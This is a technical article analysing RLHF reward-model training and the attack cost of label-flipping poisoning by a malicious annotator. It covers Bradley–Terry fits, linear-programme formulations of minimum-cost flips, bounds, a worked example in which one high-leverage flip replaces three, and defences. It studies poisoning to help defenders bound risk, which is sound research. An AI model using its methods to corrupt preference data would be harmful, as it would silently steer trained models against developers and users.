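# Reward model recovery from preference data and the assumption of optimal recovery in analyses of RLHF attack cost

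## Reward models, preference labels and what optimal recovery assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers suit people better. Annotators label which of two answers they prefer, developers train a reward model to predict those labels, and they then train the language model to score well on the reward model's predictions. A dishonest annotator can therefore influence the finished model by falsifying labels. Several theorists have tried to calculate how many false labels it would take to get a chosen result. Their calculations usually assume optimal recovery, meaning that the reward model's training works perfectly. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but real training satisfies it only approximately at best.

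### From preference pairs to a policy

Nobody can write human preferences down as a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so developers use preference data, in the form of comparisons, as a substitute, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The standard procedure for language models took shape with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between answers, and finally optimised the language model against the reward model. About 40 contractors did the labelling. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

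A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers Jacob Zuma, while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

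A reward model gives each response a score, and the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to labels. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For a prompt $x$, responses $y$ and $z$, and a reward function $r$, it sets

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } z \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,z)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

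Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 higher than another is preferred with probability of about 0.88. The model implies a single consistent ranking of the responses to a prompt, so, as Fang and colleagues point out, it cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Human preferences also drift during labelling and vary with the framing of the question, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes. When the model is wrong in such ways, training can at most find the scores that best fit the labels.

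To find that fit, developers minimise the logistic loss. Write $w_i=1$ if the annotator preferred the first response of pair $i$ and $w_i=-1$ otherwise. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_i \log \sigma\Big(w_i\big(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,z_i)\big)\Big).$$

If the reward model agrees with a pair's label by a margin of 2, that pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. Reversing the label raises this to about 2.13, and the pair's gradient then pushes the scores toward the reversed label.

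Most reward models are language models whose final layer has been replaced with a linear layer. The network turns a prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a list of $n$ numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$, and the linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues give $n$ as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Because the score is a weighted sum, the difference between the scores of responses $y$ and $z$ to the same prompt depends only on the feature difference $\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,z)$, so fitting the linear layer amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. Developers can train only the linear layer (frozen features), which is much easier to analyse, but they usually train the whole network (trained features).

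The last step changes the language model itself, which the literature calls a policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. Training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\tau>0$ sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution:

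$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Each response's old probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the products so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so in practice developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the last formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x)$, and substituted this expression into the logistic loss. The term $\tau\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The resulting loss depends only on the policy and the labels, and developers can minimise it directly on the preference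 pairs. The labels enter this loss exactly as they enter a reward model's loss, so studies of label falsification tend to treat the two methods together.

The same cancellation explains why only reward differences within a prompt matter. Adding an amount $R(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, because $R(x)$ drops out of the difference between two rewards. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the factor $e^{R(x)/\tau}$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift InstructGPT's rewards so that human-written answers scored zero on average.

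Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) prove in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that, conversely, two reward functions give the same optimal policy only if they assign the same difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt. An attacker who wants a particular policy therefore needs a particular reward function, the target reward, which is unique up to a constant for each prompt.

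### An annotator who reverses labels

Kusaka and colleagues study an attacker who works as an annotator. The attacker can set the label of a preference pair at will, including reversing it (a label flip), but cannot edit the prompt or either response. In the South African example, the attacker could record the Zuma answer as the better one but could not insert a third answer of their own.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker more freedom. The attacker can add new preference pairs, and the analysis assumes that a pair with any desired feature difference can be found. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) stresses that an attacker who flips labels has only the comparisons already in the dataset, and that some targets may be unreachable however many labels are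 flipped.

Kusaka and colleagues call the malicious annotator arguably the most realistic attacker, and the way developers collect labels gives some support to that view. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. If a team the size of InstructGPT's divided the work evenly, each contractor would supply 2.5 per cent of the labels. A single reversed label would look like ordinary disagreement, since InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. An annotator would therefore have the opportunity to attack, but whether 2.5 per cent of the labels would be enough depends on the attack cost.

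Attack cost is the number of labels the attacker flips or, if the attack adds pairs, the number of pairs added. Kusaka and colleagues mostly use a continuous version. They give each of the $N$ pairs a label probability $\theta_i$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, and measure cost by the total change in these probabilities. If ten annotators judge a pair and the attacker reverses three labels that had favoured the same response, the label probability changes by 0.3.

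A defender wants to know the fewest label flips that can reach a given target. A successful attack with 5,000 flips shows only that 5,000 are enough; a better choice of labels might need 500. If theory shows that no attack with fewer than 500 flips can succeed, the defender knows that an untrusted annotator who handles 400 labels can't reach the target. This guarantee is useful because intuition tends to underestimate the attacker. Different sets of labels can lead training to the same reward model, and an attacker can pick the set that requires the fewest flips. Kusaka and colleagues conclude that $k$ corrupted labels can reach a much wider range of targets than a count of changed labels would suggest, particularly when the dataset has far more pairs than the reward model has features.

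*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that takes an upper bound $K$ on the number of flipped labels. It discards the $K$ pairs with the largest feature differences, since reversing those would affect training most, and trains on the rest. The defender need not know which labels are false, because a flip changes the direction of a feature difference but not its size. However, the discarded pairs may all be correctly labelled, and the distortion allowed for in the analysis grows with $K/N$. The guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is set too low, but setting it too high discards good data. Provided that it is calculated for the training the defender actually runs, the minimum attack cost indicates how many flipped labels should worry a defender, but not how many labels an attacker controls.

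### The content of the assumption

Optimal recovery makes three assumptions about reward model training, each of which can fail separately. It assumes that the loss uses label probabilities instead of individual labels, that training reaches the exact minimiser of this loss, and that the minimiser is unique up to a constant per prompt.

With $d_i=r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,z_i)$ for the difference in reward on pair $i$, the loss in terms of probabilities is

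$$\mathcal{L}(r;\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\theta_i\log\sigma(d_i)+(1-\theta_i)\log\sigma(-d_i)\Big].$$

How much this substitution assumes depends on what $\theta_i$ means. If $\theta_i$ is the observed share of annotators who chose the first response, and every pair has the same number of annotators, the formula is the ordinary logistic loss up to a constant factor and adds no assumptions. But Kusaka and colleagues use $\theta_i$ for the underlying probability of that choice. A defender sees only a few labels drawn from that probability, and often just one per pair, which makes the observed share 0 or 1. The attacker is also limited to whole labels, so the minimum-cost attack may require a probability, such as 0.37, that the labels of ten annotators cannot match exactly.

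Developers don't usually minimise the loss exactly. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for each prompt together. A developer who sees overfitting has good reason to stop before the loss reaches its minimum, or to change the loss. The loss may also have no minimum. If every $\theta_i$ is 0 or 1 and some reward function ranks all the pairs as labelled, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss.

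The proof of uniqueness applies only when the features are frozen. The loss is convex, and it is strictly convex along any change to the linear layer that alters a reward difference on some pair in the dataset, so two minimisers must give the same reward differences on all those pairs. To extend this result to text outside the dataset, Kusaka and colleagues assume that every possible feature difference is a linear combination of the feature differences in the data. They regard this condition as mild when there are more pairs than features. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, has 160,800 pairs, far more than the 4,096 features of a typical model of that width. Their smallest dataset has only 3,820 pairs, so the argument does not apply to a model of that size. It also does not apply when developers train the whole network, since many sets of weights may then fit equally well, and the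 result can depend on the starting point and the training algorithm.

Nika and colleagues idealise the learner as the exact minimiser of a loss, and so do Yang and colleagues in their study of attacks. Both add to the loss a penalty on large parameter values, or on distance from the starting model, which guarantees a single minimiser. Yang and colleagues let the attacker miss the target by a small margin, but they measure the miss from the exact minimiser, so the tolerance covers only the attacker's imprecision, not the defender's.

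In their closing discussion, Kusaka and colleagues name three idealisations: one about the defender's training, that the reward model is recovered optimally, and two about the attacker, who knows the exact structure of the reward function and can adjust label probabilities directly. They tested their cost reduction in experiments but leave the theory of relaxing all three assumptions to future work, and suggest measuring how far the trained reward ends up from the target.

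If recovery is imperfect, the true cost of an attack could be higher or lower than the calculated one, or undetermined. A low-cost attack works because its few flips have the same effect on the minimiser as a larger set would. If training stops somewhere other than the minimiser, the two sets may no longer have the same effect, and the attacker may need extra flips as a margin of safety. But a learner that reacts more strongly to some pairs than the exact minimiser does could make flips on those pairs more effective, so that an attack succeeds with fewer flips than the calculated minimum. Where several reward models fit the labels equally well, the labels alone may not determine whether an attack succeeds, in which case the attack has no single cost.

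## How attack cost is calculated when recovery is optimal

Kusaka and colleagues show that if the reward model's features are frozen and training finds the exact minimum of the loss, the attacker's problem becomes a linear programme. Standard software routinely solves such problems, even with many thousands of variables. The simplification is possible because a logistic fit on frozen features depends on the labels only through a sum of feature differences weighted by the labels, so different sets of labels can produce the same reward model.

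### How labels enter the fit

The feature difference of pair $i$ is $\delta_i=\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,z_i)$, and $\mathbf r$ is the vector of the linear layer's $n$ weights. The reward difference on the pair is $\mathbf r^\top\delta_i$. The $N$ feature differences form the columns of the matrix $\Phi$, so $\Phi^\top\mathbf r$ is the vector of all the reward differences, and $\Phi\theta=\sum_i\theta_i\delta_i$ is the sum of the feature differences weighted by the labels $\theta_i$.

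The logistic loss has two terms for each pair, one weighted by $\theta_i$ and the other by $1-\theta_i$. Since $\log\sigma(-d)=\log\sigma(d)-d$, they combine into

$$\mathcal L(\mathbf r;\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^N\log\!\big(1+e^{\mathbf r^\top\delta_i}\big)-\mathbf r^\top\Phi\theta .$$

The first part contains no labels, and the second contains them only through $\Phi\theta$. Setting the gradient to zero gives the condition for the best fit,

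$$\Phi\theta=\Phi\,\sigma(\Phi^\top\mathbf r),$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Because the loss is convex, any $\mathbf r$ that satisfies this equation is a minimiser. The fitted model need not reproduce any individual label. Its errors only have to cancel out in each of the $n$ features.

When $\Phi\theta=\Phi\theta'$, the two sets of labels $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are therefore equivalent and give the same loss at every $\mathbf r$, not just at the minimum. When $\Phi\theta\neq\Phi\theta'$, they can't share a minimiser, since $\Phi\,\sigma(\Phi^\top\mathbf r)$ can't equal both sums.

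Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) proved this property of the logistic loss for linear models in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, before anyone applied it to RLHF. Their proof covers any loss $\ell$ for which $\ell(t)-\ell(-t)$ is a linear function of $t$, which includes the logistic and squared losses but not the standard hinge loss. They wanted to learn from noisy or missing labels, and a learner who can estimate the sum doesn't need to recover the labels. The same fact helps an attacker, who can control the fitted model by controlling the sum.

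The simplest equivalent labels arise in the original Bradley–Terry setting, where each competitor has its own score and shares no features with the others. There the label-weighted sum amounts to a list of win totals. Suppose response A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes how reversing all three results leaves each competitor's number of wins, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. An attacker who did this would use three flips and achieve nothing, so an attack that includes such a cycle of flips can leave it out and use three fewer.

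### Six pairs and one feature

The attack cost is also lower when some pairs influence the fit more than others. An example is a reward model with a single feature and six preference pairs, each labelled once.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 | $\Phi\theta$ | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Clean labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.377 |
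| First three flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.377 |
| Only the fourth flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.377 |

Four of the pairs have a difference of 1, so the condition for the best fit is

$$4\sigma(r)+2\sigma(2r)+3\sigma(3r)=\Phi\theta .$$

At $r=0.377$ the three terms are about 2.37, 1.36 and 2.27, which sum to the required 6. Since $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, reversing the sign of $r$ changes the total from 6 to $9-6=3$. Both attacks lower $\Phi\theta$ to 3, so both produce a weight of −0.377. If the feature were response length, the clean model would score longer responses higher, and either attack would make it score shorter ones higher by the same margin.

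The first attack flips three labels and the second flips one. The fourth pair has three times the feature difference of each of the first three, so its label has three times the effect on the sum. A defender who saw only the first attack and counted its flipped labels would put the attack cost at three flips instead of one.

### Finding the cheapest labels

In general, let $\theta_O$ be the clean labels and $\theta_A$ any labels that lead training to the target reward. If the attacker specifies the target as a weight vector $\mathbf r_A$, then $\theta_A=\sigma(\Phi^\top\mathbf r_A)$ will do, since these are the probabilities that the target reward itself predicts. If the target is whatever an existing attack produces, $\theta_A$ can be that attack's labels. With $\zeta=\theta-\theta_O$ for the change the attacker makes, the first theorem in Kusaka and colleagues reduces the minimum-cost attack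 to

$$\min_\zeta\|\zeta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),\qquad -\theta_O\le\zeta\le 1-\theta_O .$$

The equation ensures that the new labels are equivalent to $\theta_A$. The inequalities (box constraints) keep every label probability between 0 and 1. When the cost is the total change in label probabilities, $\|\zeta\|_1=\sum_i|\zeta_i|$, the attacker can turn the problem into a linear programme by writing each $\zeta_i$ as a non-negative increase minus a non-negative decrease. The solution never costs more than the original attack, because $\theta_A$ already satisfies the constraints.

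If no feature difference is redundant, $\Phi$ has rank $n$ and the equation imposes $n$ conditions on $N$ numbers. For HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs and a model with 4,096 features, the labels could therefore move in 156,704 independent directions without affecting the fit. However, the box constraints rule out much of this movement, because a label at 1 can only decrease and a label at 0 can only increase. With one annotator per pair, every clean label is 0 or 1.

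For whole clean labels the programme has a simpler form. Swap the two responses in each pair where necessary, so that the clean annotator always prefers the first. Every entry of $\theta_O$ is then 1, and the attacker chooses what fraction $u_i$ of each label to flip:

$$\min_u\sum_i u_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i u_i\delta_i=\sum_i u^A_i\delta_i,\qquad 0\le u_i\le 1,$$

where $u^A$ records the flips of the original attack. A programme of this kind always has a cheapest solution in which at most $n$ of the fractions lie strictly between 0 and 1. When pairs far outnumber features, the cheapest attack therefore flips most of the labels it uses completely or not at all, although rounding the rest to whole labels disturbs the fit slightly.

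In the six-pair example, the equation is $\zeta_1+\zeta_2+\zeta_3+3\zeta_4+\zeta_5+2\zeta_6=-3$. One unit of cost can change the left-hand side by at most 3, so every attack has a cost of at least 1. Flipping the fourth label has a cost of 1, so it is the minimum-cost attack.

Yang and colleagues study the problem with whole labels. They prove that, for DPO with a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, flipping one label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector, whatever the current parameters. This is because labels enter the loss only through a sum. The attacker must then choose a subset of these vectors that adds up to a prescribed total, and deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard. Allowing fractional flips avoids this difficulty. The linear programme's minimum can't exceed the number of whole flips needed to reach the same target exactly, because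 every attack with whole labels also satisfies the fractional problem's constraints. A defender who relies on this minimum therefore won't overestimate that number.

### Bounds on the minimum

Solving the programme gives the cost for only one dataset and one target, so Kusaka and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds to show what the cost depends on in general. Both bounds use the matrix $P=\Phi^\dagger\Phi$, where $\Phi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$. Multiplying by $P$ projects a list of $N$ label changes onto the row space of $\Phi$, which has at most $n$ dimensions. Any label change $\zeta$ splits into a part $P\zeta$ that affects the fit and a remainder $\zeta-P\zeta$ that does not, because $\Phi(\zeta-P\zeta)=0$. If $z=\theta_A-\theta_O$ denotes the original attack's changes, every equivalent attack $\zeta$ satisfies $P\zeta=Pz$.

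The lower bound follows in one line. For any equivalent attack,

$$\|Pz\|_2^2=(Pz)^\top\zeta\le\|Pz\|_\infty\,\|\zeta\|_1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\zeta\|_1\ge\frac{\|Pz\|_2^2}{\|Pz\|_\infty},$$

where $\|Pz\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $Pz$. This is their Theorem 2 for the case where cost is the total change in label probabilities. They prove it by way of the dual linear programme, leaving out the box constraints. The bound is the cost the attacker would face if every unit could be as effective as a flip on the pair with the largest entry. A real dataset may have few such pairs, and the box constraints allow the attacker to use each only once, so the true minimum is often higher.

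Yang and colleagues reason similarly about whole flips. They divide the length of the total gradient shift the target requires by the largest shift a single flip could cause. Their bound needs only a limit on the size of the features, and it ignores how the differences in the dataset are arranged.

For an upper bound, the natural candidate is the change $Pz$ itself, which is the original attack without its ineffective part. Its drawback is that $\theta_O+Pz$ may contain probabilities below 0 or above 1. Theorem 3 corrects this by averaging $\theta_O+Pz$ with the original $\theta_A$. Let $\alpha^*$ be the furthest distance by which any entry of $\theta_O+Pz$ lies outside the interval from 0 to 1, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the smallest distance from any entry of $\theta_A$ to the ends of that interval. The weighted average always satisfies the box constraints, which gives

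$$\text{minimum cost}\;\le\;\min\left\{\left\|\frac{\alpha^* z+\bar\alpha\,Pz}{\alpha^*+\bar\alpha}\right\|,\;\|z\|\right\}.$$

For an attack that uses 0/1 labels, $\bar\alpha=0$. If the projected labels leave the box anywhere, all the weight then falls on $\theta_A$, and the upper bound equals the original cost. The projected labels will usually leave the box, because a projection tends to spread small changes of both signs across the whole dataset, and any increase to a label that is already 1 is enough. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees almost no saving for attacks with 0/1 labels, even where the linear programme finds a large one.

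The six-pair example shows both bounds at work. Take flipping the first three labels as the original attack. The squared feature differences add up to 17, so

$$Pz=-\tfrac{3}{17}(1,1,1,3,1,2).$$

Its squared length and its largest absolute entry are both $9/17$, so the lower bound is 1, which is the true minimum. The projected labels $\theta_O+Pz$ are about 0.82, 0.82, 0.82, 0.47, −0.18 and −0.35. The last two are impossible because labels can't be negative, so Theorem 3 gives an upper bound of 3, which is no reduction.

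The upper bound changes if the calculation starts from the target reward's predictions, which are about 0.41 for the pairs with a difference of 1, 0.24 for the fourth and 0.32 for the sixth. These labels are equivalent to the others. Adopting them directly would cost 3.26, but because they lie inside the box, Theorem 3 can use the projection, and its bound drops to about 2.15. The upper bound therefore depends on which equivalent labels the calculation starts from, while the true minimum and the lower bound do not. Kusaka and colleagues call their bounds tight only in the sense that they coincide for some label changes, and for a given attack they can be far apart.

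The total size of the projected change, $\|Pz\|_1$, is $27/17$ here, or about 1.59, which is between the minimum cost of 1 and the original cost of 3. It is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the minimum cost, because the projected labels may leave the box. Projecting can also increase the cost, because it minimises the sum of squared changes rather than the sum of absolute changes. An attacker who started by flipping only the fourth label would see the cost rise from 1 to 1.59.

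Kusaka and colleagues advise that when an untrusted annotator labels $k$ pairs, the defender should treat every target whose lower bound is at most $k$ as reachable. This is cautious, since some of those targets may require more than $k$ labels.

### Richer features

Adding features to the reward model can raise the minimum attack cost but cannot lower it, provided the model can represent the target reward both before and after the addition. Proposition 4 in Kusaka and colleagues compares two frozen feature maps, where the row space of the first matrix $\Phi_1$ lies within that of the second, $\Phi_2$. If both can represent the target reward, the minimum cost under $\Phi_1$ is no greater than under $\Phi_2$. In the proof, each feature contributes an equation the attacker must satisfy, and any change that satisfies the equations for $\Phi_2$ also satisfies those for $\Phi_1$.

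Suppose the reward model in the example gains a second feature, whose difference is 1 on the fourth pair and 0 on the others. The target still has a weight of −0.377 on the first feature and has a weight of 0 on the second. The new equation forces the fourth label probability to equal the target's prediction of 0.244. The attacker can now lower it by only 0.756, which contributes $3\times0.756=2.268$ of the 3 units needed in the first feature. The remaining 0.732 has to come from the first three pairs, which adds 0.732 to the cost. The minimum cost rises from 1 to about 1.49.

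Kusaka and colleagues take the proposition to suggest that models with more features are more robust to label flipping, but it only covers the case where one feature map is an enlarged version of the other. Two language models with 4,096 and 5,120 features will not generally be related this way, so the proposition can't be used to rank them. It also holds the target fixed. A richer model can represent rewards that a simpler one can't, and some of these may take few label flips to reach.

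### When no saving is possible

With enough features the attacker has no alternatives left. Suppose that the target labels $\theta_A$ are all 0 or 1 and that some weights $\mathbf r$ separate them perfectly, meaning that $\mathbf r^\top\delta_i>0$ wherever the label is 1 and $\mathbf r^\top\delta_i<0$ wherever it is 0. Let $\theta$ be any equivalent labels. Since $\Phi\theta=\Phi\theta_A$,

$$\sum_i(\theta_{A,i}-\theta_i)\,\mathbf r^\top\delta_i=0 .$$

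Both factors are non-negative where the target label is 1 and non-positive where it is 0, so their product is never negative. A sum of non-negative terms can be zero only if every term is zero, and since $\mathbf r^\top\delta_i$ is never zero, $\theta$ must equal $\theta_A$. Perfectly separable labels therefore have no equivalents, and the attacker has to change every clean label that differs from its target. Conversely, if no weights separate the target labels perfectly, Gordan's theorem on linear inequalities implies that other equivalent labels exist, though they may not require less change to the clean labels.

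In the extended example, which has two features, flipping the first three labels produces 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Weights of −1 and 4 separate these labels because they give a reward difference of 1 on the fourth pair and negative differences on the rest. The single flip that was equivalent to this attack with one feature no longer is, and the attack can't be done with fewer than three flips.

Separable labels also break the assumption of optimal recovery, because the logistic loss then has no minimum. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) recall the classical condition that a finite best fit exists only if every non-zero choice of weights gets at least one observation right and at least one wrong. For separable labels, the argument above still shows that no other weights give the same loss, but the attacker has no exact minimiser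 to aim at.

In their language-model experiments, Kusaka and colleagues found no saving on Social-Reasoning-RLHF, a dataset of 3,820 pairs. They attribute this to the models having more features than the dataset has training pairs. They held back 20 per cent of the data for testing, which would leave 3,056 pairs, slightly fewer than the 3,072 features of their smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires no more pairs than features, some choice of weights will produce any given set of reward differences, so every set of 0/1 labels is separable. The projection $P$ is then the identity matrix, and for whole labels the lower bound equals the number of flips in the original attack. Kusaka and colleagues also report that all their language-model feature matrices had full row rank, which is impossible for this dataset if it has fewer pairs than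 features.

A few hundred extra pairs would probably not have helped. Candès and Sur cite a result by Thomas Cover for balanced random labels unrelated to the features. In large datasets, such labels are almost certainly separable with fewer than two observations per feature, and almost certainly not separable with more. They show that when the labels do depend on the features, as real preferences presumably do, separability persists above two observations per feature. The stronger the dependence, the more observations per feature are needed to eliminate separability.

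Even when equivalent labels exist, the original attack may already be the cheapest of them. Duality gives an exact test for this. Order each pair so that the clean annotator prefers the first response. The flips of an attack are then the cheapest possible if and only if some vector $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda^\top\delta_i\ge1\ \text{ for every flipped pair},\qquad \lambda^\top\delta_i\le1\ \text{ for every other pair.}$$

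To see that the condition is sufficient, take any equivalent attack $u$. Since $\sum_i(u_i-u_i^A)\delta_i=0$, the difference in cost is

$$\sum_i(u_i-u^A_i)=\sum_i(u_i-u^A_i)(1-\lambda^\top\delta_i).$$

Both factors on the right are zero or negative for a flipped pair and zero or positive for any other pair, so the total is at least zero. In other words, an attacker can reduce the cost of an attack unless a threshold on some linear score of the feature difference separates the flipped pairs from all the others.

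In the one-feature example, reordering turns the last two differences into −1 and −2. If only the fourth label is flipped, $\lambda=1/2$ passes the test because it gives the fourth pair a score of 1.5 and every other pair at most 0.5. If the first three labels are flipped, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 1 to put those pairs above the threshold and at most $1/3$ to keep the fourth pair below it. No $\lambda$ meets both conditions, and another attack has a lower attack cost.

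### Costs on synthetic data

Kusaka and colleagues measured the reduction in attack cost on artificial preference data with frozen features. They drew the features of every response independently from a standard normal distribution, with 1,000 or 3,000 features per response, and plotted results for datasets on the scale of 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. In the clean data, annotators always preferred the first response. One of the two original attacks flipped each label with probability 0.1. The other was based on RLHFPoison, a published attack designed to make a language model's answers longer. The adapted version favoured responses with a high value of the first feature and also flipped 10 per cent of the labels. They then used the linear programme to find lower-cost labels for each attack, and repeated every comparison on five random datasets. Varying the number of annotators per pair from 1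 to 10 made little difference to the cost.

Kusaka and colleagues observed savings for both attacks once the dataset had about five times as many pairs as features. For random flips, we can also predict roughly where savings should begin using the duality test, which checks whether a linear function with a constant term can separate the flipped pairs from the rest. For normally distributed features and random labels split 90 to 10, Candès and Sur calculated that the threshold for separation is 0.255 features per observation, or about 3.9 observations per feature. In their simulations with 4,000 observations, the transition fell between 0.24 and 0.28 features per observation, or about 3.6 to 4.2 observations per feature.

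The random-flip attack thus has two thresholds. Below two pairs per feature, the attacker has no equivalent labels. Between two and about 3.9, equivalent labels exist, but none lowers the attack cost. The reduction in cost starts from zero at about 3.9 and grows as pairs per feature increase, so it is plausible that it became visible in the plots at around five.

With random features, the projection keeps a fraction $n/N$ of the squared length of $z$ and spreads it over the whole dataset. When pairs greatly outnumber features, the entries of $Pz$ are approximately normal with variance $0.1\,n/N$, so their average absolute size is about $0.25\sqrt{n/N}$. With 100 pairs per feature, this is 0.025 per pair, a quarter of the original attack's 0.1. Kusaka and colleagues found that whenever $\|Pz\|_1$ was smaller than the original cost, the minimum cost was smaller still. By this rough estimate,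 the attacker in this setting could expect to save at least three-quarters of the flips, before any rounding to whole labels.

In the experiments, $\|Pz\|_1$ was about 3 to 4 times the lower bound, and the minimum cost always lay between the two. Theorem 3 does not guarantee that the minimum cost stays below $\|Pz\|_1$, and for whole labels its guarantee would usually have given no saving. The same normal approximation explains the gap. The ratio of $\|Pz\|_1$ to the lower bound equals the average absolute entry of $Pz$ times the largest absolute entry, divided by the mean square. Among 10,000 to 100,000 normal variables, the largest is typically 4 to 4.5 standard deviations from zero and the average absolute value is 0.8 standard deviations, so the ratio should be between about 3.2 and 3.6. It grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. A defender who relies on the lower bound in such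 a setting may therefore underestimate the cost of an attack, but by no more than a factor of about 4.

The saving grew in proportion to the number of pairs for random flips, but more slowly for the RLHFPoison attack. The duality test suggests why. An attack that flipped the pairs whose preferred response had the largest shortfall in the first feature would pass the test at any dataset size, with $\lambda$ pointing along that feature, so its cost could never be reduced. RLHFPoison also filters pairs for quality, so it does not follow this rule exactly, but its choices are probably much closer to it than random flips are. The large savings for random flips are partly due to the inefficiency of random flipping.

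The clean labels in the synthetic data are also unrelated to the features, unlike real preferences. An annotator who judges responses by qualities that the features capture will produce labels that are easier to separate, so equivalent labels may become available only at a higher ratio of pairs to features than in these experiments. Correlation between features should matter less, since Candès and Sur's threshold for normally distributed features does not depend on their correlations, provided that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

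## What finite and noisy comparisons recover

Kusaka and colleagues calculate attack cost as if training fits the label probabilities themselves. A real defender has only a sample of labels, and labelling again would produce a somewhat different sample. Each set of labels therefore leads to a slightly different reward model, even if training finds the exact minimum of the loss every time.

Let $\theta$ be the label probabilities and $\hat\theta$ the labels the defender observes. With frozen features, the ideal weights $\mathbf r^*$ and the fitted weights $\hat{\mathbf r}$ satisfy

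$$\Phi\theta=\Phi\,\sigma(\Phi^\top\mathbf r^*),\qquad \Phi\hat\theta=\Phi\,\sigma(\Phi^\top\hat{\mathbf r}).$$

The gap between the two reward models thus comes entirely from $\Phi(\hat\theta-\theta)$, the chance variation in the label-weighted feature sum.

Whether this gap affects an attacker depends on what the attacker can see. Kusaka and colleagues assume the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, so the clean labels $\theta_O$ can represent the observed labels and the cost calculation doesn't have to account for chance. An annotator who sees only their own batch has to choose which labels to flip without knowing what labels the other annotators will give.

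### How quickly the error shrinks

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of a reward model that is linear in fixed features. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that feature vectors have length at most $L$, and that both the true and the fitted weight vectors have length at most $B$. If the feature differences span every direction, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

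$$\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big((\hat{\mathbf r}-\mathbf r^*)^\top\delta_i\big)^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{n+\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\gamma^2N}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}},$$

for some constant $C$. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences on the dataset's own pairs. Four times as many pairs halve the bound, and no other estimator can improve on this rate in general.

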